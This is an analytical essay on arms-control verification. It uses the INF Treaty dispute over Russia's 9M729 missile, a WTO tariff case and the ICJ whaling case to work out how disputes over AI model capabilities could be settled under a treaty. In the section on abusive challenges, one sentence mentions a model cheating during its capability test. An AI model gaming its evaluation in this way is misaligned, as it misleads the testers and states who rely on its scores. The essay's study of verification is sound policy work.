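The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission in which the parties could discuss compliance. Any party could call a meeting, and the others had to attend. In November 2016 the United States convened the commission's first meeting since 2000. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part as successors to the Soviet Union. The commission met again in December 2017. The participants agreed that the treaty was important but made no progress on the missile. According to American officials, Russia had already begun to deploy it.

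In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. In December his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and show that it couldn't fly a banned distance, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania couldn't be converted to fire cruise missiles. TASS's *Russia suggests measures to raise US grievances concerning INF Treaty* adds that Russia wanted steps on drones and target missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, who led American arms control policy, argued that inspecting the missile wouldn't show how far it could fly.

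Russia went ahead with a display near Moscow on 23 January. SpaceWar reports that just over 20 foreign military officials attended, none from a NATO country. They saw a launcher and the missile's canister, but The Diplomat (2019) notes that the missile itself wasn't on view. Russian officers said it was slightly longer than the older 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and a different guidance system. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* reports that the new launcher carried four missiles instead of two. American officials stayed away and dismissed the event as public relations.

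Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August. In *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's opening remarks at the briefing*, Ryabkov (2019) placed all the blame on the United States and repeated that it had presented no evidence.

### Would inspections have helped?

Thompson was right that nobody can see a missile's range by looking at its canister. A demonstration flight wouldn't have proved much either, because Russia could have chosen the missile and limited its fuel. But inspectors who could measure the fuel tank, weigh the missile and examine the engine could have estimated its range much better than they could from a distance. The United States would also have learned something if Russia had refused. In exchange, the United States would have had to let Russians examine the launchers in Romania.

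The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reports that Russia made another proposal in September 2019, after the treaty ended: both sides would refrain from deploying such missiles, and the talks could have included verification of the 9M729. NATO immediately rejected the idea. Its members believed Russia had already deployed the missile, so a freeze would have left Russia with an advantage. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, mentions another exchange of proposals in December 2021 and January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

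It is also unclear how much either government wanted to save the treaty. In 2007, a Russian defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. Trump was also concerned about China. Better inspections could have shown who was right about the 9M729, but they wouldn't have removed either country's reasons for wanting such missiles.

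### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

The best public evidence of the missile's range appeared six years after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and twice in 2022. Fragments from an attack on 5 October carried the marking "9M729". Ukrainian prosecutors say this missile flew more than 1,200 km, two and a half times the maximum range Russia had claimed. In February 2026, Reuters reported that outside experts who examined pictures of debris from several attacks thought it very likely came from the 9M729.

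The distance figure comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Russia could have improved the missile after 2019. Still, the evidence fits the American account much better than the Russian one, and it became public only because Russia used the missile.

### Why nobody could settle the dispute

The treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, seven years before the first tests of the 9M729. The drafters designed the inspections mainly to confirm that the two countries had destroyed their old missiles and weren't making more. Even before 2001, inspectors could visit only certain types of site, so they might not have been able to examine a new missile at a test range.

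The commission was a meeting of the parties, with no independent members to rule on the evidence, so it could resolve the dispute only if Russia and the United States agreed. No outside body had the right to examine the missile. Each government decided for itself, and in its own favour, whether the treaty covered the 9M729.

Secret evidence made agreement harder. The United States could brief its allies, and they gradually came to agree with it. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general called a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment". In December the alliance's foreign ministers stated it as a fact. They may have been persuaded by the intelligence, by a wish to support the United States, or both. Other countries had to choose which government to believe. Secrecy also let Russia avoid discussing the 9M729 as long as the United States didn't name it in public.

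An earlier dispute also had no neutral judge, but it ended differently. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar in its interior. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. A radar's location and direction are visible from space, but a cruise missile's fuel capacity is not. Relations between the two countries were also improving in the late 1980s, whereas they were getting worse in the 2010s.

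### Which of these problems would recur with AI

A dispute over an AI model would have the same difficulty, because a treaty based on capability would cover what a model can do, not just what it has done in a test. A test score shows only the least a model can do, just as a 480 km flight shows only that a missile can fly at least that far. A model is harder to assess than a missile, which has a fuel tank that someone could measure.

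The problem of combining tests could also recur. Suppose a developer gives a model powerful hacking tools in an internal experiment that the treaty exempts, then releases it with weaker tools. A challenging state might have evidence of a high score from the experiment and a low score from the public version. Like the United States, it would have to show that both results came from the same system. This would be much easier than it was for the missile if the state could get the cryptographic fingerprints of both sets of weights. But if the developer had trained the model further between the tests, the fingerprints would differ, and the developer could argue that the high score belonged to a different model.

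Secret evidence would be a problem in disputes over closed models. A challenging state might learn about a model from a spy, an intercepted message or an employee it needs to protect. It might also have tested the public version on classified tasks it couldn't share. With an open model, the state could publish the tasks and let other countries repeat the test, which nobody could do with the 9M729.

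A neutral test would be technically easier for an AI model than for the missile. To measure the missile's range directly, a third party would have had to get one from Russia and fly it until the fuel ran out. A developer can copy a model in minutes or hours, and several institutes already know how to test one. But the developer's home state would have to allow the test, and it would worry about theft of the model.

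The drafters chose to end inspections and not to provide for an independent decider, and an AI treaty need not repeat those choices. Delay would be a greater problem. The United States took about five years from the first tests to raise the 9M729 with Russia, and the missile was still in use more than a decade later. In five years, an AI developer would have replaced a disputed model many times.

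Correcting a violation would also be harder with an AI model than with a missile. If Russia had agreed to destroy its 9M729s, inspectors could have watched the destruction and counted the missiles, although Russia might have hidden some. A home state could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives.

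## Settling disputes over whether a foreign AI model is covered

The INF Treaty gave the United States and Russia a forum to discuss their dispute over the 9M729 missile, but it gave no one the authority to decide it. An AI treaty could give that authority to testers, experts, the member states or a court. The best choice depends on what the dispute is about.

### Facts, method and meaning

A *dispute over facts* concerns what the model can do. In the earlier example, the home state may doubt the challenging state's report that the model completed 57 of the 100 tasks. Testers can settle this by rerunning the test.

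A *dispute over method* concerns whether a test was fair. Both states may accept that the model scored 44 with default prompts and 57 after weeks spent improving them, but disagree about how much effort a fair test requires. Repeating the tests would not settle this, because it would reproduce the same scores. Experts who took part in neither test are the best people to judge.

A *dispute over meaning* is about whether the treaty's words apply to the model. For example, parties may disagree about whether a model has "completed" a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts. No measurement can settle that, so arbitrators, judges or the treaty's members must decide. The same problem arises if a treaty covers models that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues relay Righetti's point that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to give such help.

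Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague language, but a treaty must also define the operations it counts. Their draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever total is higher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Both drafts ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format would be over the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Under Miotti's wording, it could argue that two 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, reducing its total to 0.75 × 10^24.

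A state that is losing one argument may switch to another, as Russia did when it first denied that its missile existed and then disputed its range. A treaty could therefore require both states to list their objections within the first few days of a dispute and allow later additions only if new evidence appears.

### New electronics under an old agreement

A World Trade Organization (WTO) case shows how a tribunal can apply the wording of an old agreement to new technology. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 abolished import duties on many electronic products. The EU later charged duties of up to 14% on computer monitors that could also show video, television set-top boxes that could record, and printers that could also scan, copy or fax. Lexgo's *European Union to reduce high tech product tariffs* reports that the United States, Japan and Taiwan requested a WTO panel in August 2008.

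Conconi and Howse (2012), in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products*, explain that the EU considered these products consumer goods, which the agreement didn't cover. The EU also argued that members should review the product list before extending it to new devices. The complainants replied that an agreement limited to the technology of 1996 would soon be obsolete.

The panel ruled against the EU on all three products in August 2010. It found that the negotiators' general description of monitors covered those with a type of connector invented later. It interpreted "modem" in the description of set-top boxes to mean any device that connects the box to the internet. It added that a box with enough extra functions might no longer be a set-top box, and that customs officials would have to judge this case by case.

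The panel read the description of photocopiers much more narrowly. The EU wanted to classify some of the printers as photocopiers, which were subject to duty. The official notes on photocopiers described parts such as lenses and mirrors, so the panel limited the category to older, analogue machines.

In an AI treaty, a rule on models "able to break into a company network without human help" would also apply to models built in ways nobody has yet invented, unlike a rule on "neural networks with more than a trillion parameters".

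The EU said in October 2010 that it would comply with the WTO ruling, but it had wanted to renegotiate the agreement instead. AJOT's *EU accepts WTO ruling on technology goods* quotes an EU diplomat who objected that litigation over a few products shouldn't divert attention from wider negotiations. This objection is stronger for AI, because a panel that reads a treaty broadly could impose duties on a military project that a government never agreed to include. But renegotiation usually requires the consent of the state whose model is in dispute, and that state may prefer to leave the question open.

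### Who decides what counts as research

In the whaling case, a government had exempted its own nationals, much as a home state might declare its own developer's model exempt. The members of the 1946 whaling convention agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but Article VIII still lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan issued permits for a programme called JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia sued in May 2010.

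According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), whether a state's whaling programme qualifies as scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. They didn't define scientific research and weren't persuaded by the four criteria that Australia proposed. They found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of non-lethal methods.

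ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* quotes the court's conclusion that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, but that the evidence didn't justify its design and implementation. The permits therefore fell outside the exemption. The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* explains why he voted against that finding.

The court's approach let it review a scientific method without redoing the science. An AI panel could similarly ask whether the home institute's test was a reasonable way to find out what the model can do. If the institute never tried better prompts or a higher token limit, the panel could reject the score of 44 without having to determine the correct one.

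The case also shows how a state can act before its reviewers finish. Japan started JARPA II in November 2005, a year before the whaling commission's scientists held their final review of the previous programme, which had killed more than 6,700 minke whales. After the judgment Japan ended JARPA II, but it began another research programme in 2015 and left the convention in 2019.

### From questions to a court

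A treaty could offer several steps, starting with the cheapest:

| Step | Best suited to | Time | Access needed | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with a deadline | Misunderstandings | 5 to 10 days | Records only | The home state can give evasive answers |
| Joint repeat test | Facts | About 3 weeks | The disputed version, both sides' code and logs | The states may disagree about effort |
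| Third institute or expert panel | Facts and method | About 5 weeks | The same, plus a neutral place to test | Few testers are both skilled and neutral |
| Vote of the parties | Meaning, for future cases | Days | A summary of the evidence | States may vote with their allies |
| Arbitration or a court | Meaning | Weeks for arbitration; 2 to 4 years for a court | Documents and expert witnesses | States must consent, and courts are slow |

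The times for the two testing steps and for arbitration are rough estimates. UK AISI and CAISI published scores for Kimi K3 a week after its release, so completing a joint test in three weeks seems achievable if the states have already agreed on a protocol.

Questions are worth asking even if the states distrust each other, because the home state can use its records to check whether both institutes tested the same version.

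The protocol for the joint test should fix the prompts, tools, number of attempts and token limit, and the developer should register the model version's cryptographic fingerprint. Both institutes then run the test and exchange logs. They may still disagree about the protocol if a new technique has appeared since they wrote it.

A third institute can then run its own test while a panel judges the method. Each state could name one expert to the panel, and those two could choose a third from a list agreed in advance. If either state could reject every candidate, the home state could delay the case until it had replaced the model.

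Member states can vote quickly but have little reason to be impartial about a particular model. They are better suited to clarifying a general rule, such as how many attempts a test should allow, for models that nobody has yet challenged.

Courts give reasons that other states can examine, and the International Court of Justice described its whaling judgment as final and binding. But that judgment took three years and ten months, and the WTO panel took about two years. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro in 99 days, and at that pace it could have released 14 more versions during the whaling case. Arbitrators could be much faster if they ruled only on the treaty's wording and started while the tests were still running.

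The International Court of Justice could hear Australia's whaling case against Japan because both countries had filed declarations accepting its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force, so an AI treaty would need its own clause giving a court or arbitrators the power to rule.

### Dispute clauses in the AI drafts

The drafts range from a duty to talk to a council that can call for sanctions:

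| Text | First step | If that fails | Can the accused state block a ruling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti's draft | Consultation | Negotiation or other peaceful means the states choose | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Negotiation | Other peaceful means, including help from the members' conference | Yes |
| ISIA draft | Reply within 5 days | Majority vote of a 15-member council | Not alone |
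| Scher and colleagues' draft | Reply within 5 days | Consensus of the United States and China | Yes, if it is one of those two |

Of these, only the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, is a treaty that governments have negotiated. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no threshold for dangerous models. Under Article 29, the conference of its members can help them reach a "friendly settlement" of a dispute but can't impose one.

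The ISIA draft accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* is stricter. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The draft shortens the deadline for an explanation from the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and says even five may be too long. The complaining state can then ask the Executive Council to rule, and the Council can order an inspection, require extra monitoring, make the accused state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The Council tries to reach consensus on matters of substance, but votes if it hasn't reached one after 24 hours. The voting rules don't exclude the accuser or the accused.

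Scher and colleagues keep these deadlines, but under their two-member Council, doubt about a model would oddly stop its training beforehand and protect its home state afterwards. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run of more than 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts, so either country can stop the other's run. Once a model exists, both countries must agree before either can be found to have broken the agreement, so the accused country can block the finding.

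Cass-Beggs and colleagues' proposal for a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* includes an adjudication mechanism among the institutions states might set up. None of the four texts in the table has a procedure specifically for disputed test scores.

### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the whaling case, Australia brought the complaint, but the court's wording suggests that gaps in the evidence counted against Japan, which had claimed the exemption. The ISIA draft goes further and presumes that the aim is superintelligence if a state permits unauthorised development above the training limits.

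A home state could reasonably object to a demand for absolute proof, since nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. The treaty could instead require the home state to show that the model stays below the threshold in an agreed test with a fixed amount of effort.

The burden of proof could also shift during the case. The challenging state would first have to give a good reason for doubt, such as a score above the threshold with the logs to support it. The home state would then have to show that the model is exempt, because it can order its developer to hand over the training records and the disputed version of the model, which the challenging state usually can't get without help.

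### The model's status during a dispute

Suppose questions take 5 days, a joint test 21, a third institute's test 28 and the panel's ruling 7. The dispute would then last 61 days, more than 60% of the time between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. When a model is replaced that quickly, its status during the dispute may matter as much as the final ruling.

If a challenged model counts as covered while the dispute is pending, a rival can delay a product just by filing a complaint, but if it counts as exempt, the home state benefits from prolonging the case. The EU's AI Act takes the first, stricter approach for models above its computation threshold.

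A treaty could instead restrict only actions that can't be undone. The developer could keep selling access to the model but couldn't publish its weights or send them abroad. It would also have to preserve a copy of the disputed version so that testers could still examine it after an update. This compromise would be too weak if the model might cause a catastrophe merely by running, so a panel would need the power to order a temporary pause in that case.

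Missed deadlines should have automatic consequences. If the home state is late, the model becomes covered until that state complies. If the challenging state is late, the temporary restrictions end.

### Refused access and secret evidence

A home state that expects its model to score high will refuse a test if refusing has no consequence. A treaty could therefore treat a finished model as covered if its home state refuses every reasonable way of testing it, just as the ISIA could reject a training run for lack of access.

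The home state may have an honest reason to refuse a test, such as fear of theft, so it should get a choice of test sites, such as the developer's premises, a neutral institute or a jointly guarded data centre if one exists. If it refuses them all, the model should be treated as covered, but the state should not be found in breach of the treaty, because a refusal doesn't prove what the model can do. If the challenging state won't show the panel its tasks and logs, the panel should disregard its score.

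Some evidence will come from spies or classified tests. The ISIA draft allows closed technical sessions, but if a panel relied on them, the home state would have to answer evidence it couldn't see, as Russia complained in the missile dispute. Intelligence services also commonly share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on. A treaty could let secret evidence justify a new test but not decide the case. The panel would then base its ruling on the new results, which both states could examine.

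This doesn't work if the home state denies that the model exists. Investigators would have to search for it, and the ISIA draft gives a state 24 hours to let them into a suspected site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This might stop someone from taking chips away by truck, but a developer could send the weights over a network and delete the originals in much less than 24 hours.

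### Deterring abusive challenges

A state could use repeated challenges to delay a rival's products or learn its secrets. The ISIA draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, and the Council must approve each one. This protects the host, but all challengers share the limit, so a state friendly to the host could use up part of it by requesting harmless inspections early in the year, if the Council approved them. A limit on how many challenges each state can make would avoid this.

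Making the losing challenger pay for the tests would mainly deter poor countries. One test might need about $600,000 of computing, which is trivial for a large state trying to delay a leading product. Such a state might care more about losing privileges. For example, after two failed challenges in a year, its next challenge could proceed without temporary restrictions on the model.

A failed claim alone shouldn't count as abuse. A state that submits a score of 57 with complete logs has acted reasonably even if a later test gives 46. The penalty should apply only if the panel finds that the state had no serious evidence or concealed something important, such as the fact that the model cheated during its test.

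### Public weights and updated models

Disputes over facts are easier to settle once a model's weights are public, but nobody can recall the copies after a ruling. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using such models. They rely instead on their draft's limit on further training, because large modifications take enough computing power that inspectors might notice them. A treaty could also require developers to announce a release weeks ahead, so that other states could challenge it before the weights were public.

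A ruling on a closed model is of little use if the developer can escape it with an update. To prevent this, a finding of coverage could apply to every later version built on the same base, until the home state shows that a version falls below the threshold. An exemption should apply only to the version that the panel examined, because more training can add abilities, as it did between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

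This rule would burden developers that make harmless updates to a covered model. A short test could identify versions that have clearly lost the dangerous ability, for instance because the developer compressed the model to run on a phone.

### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose the challenging state submits its score of 57 and the logs. The home state replies on day 5 that its own institute got 44 with default prompts. A joint review finds no cheating or broken tasks, so the states now disagree only about how much effort testers should put into getting the model to perform well. A third institute tests the model on 100 new tasks with an agreed amount of effort and reports a score of 52 on day 54. The panel accepts this as the best measurement and rules on day 61.

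| | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the burden of proof | The home state must show with 95% confidence that the model is below 50 | The challenging state must show with 95% confidence that it is above 50 |
| Score needed | 41 or less for exemption | 59 or more for coverage |
| Status during the dispute | Covered | Exempt |
| Result with a score of 52 | Covered | Exempt |

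The panel reaches opposite results under the strict and lenient rules, even with the same measurements. Under the strict rules, the developer has to meet the treaty's duties from the first day and keep meeting them after the ruling, while under the lenient rules it never has to meet them.

The two sets of rules agree only if the third institute's score is 41 or less, or 59 or more. If the model's true success rate is exactly 50%, the rules will disagree about nine times in ten.

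More testing would narrow the gap, but slowly. The test would need about 1,700 tasks for a score of 52% to show with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 50%. If each task required an unpublished software flaw at the $50,000 to $100,000 quoted earlier, the flaws alone would cost $85 million to $170 million.
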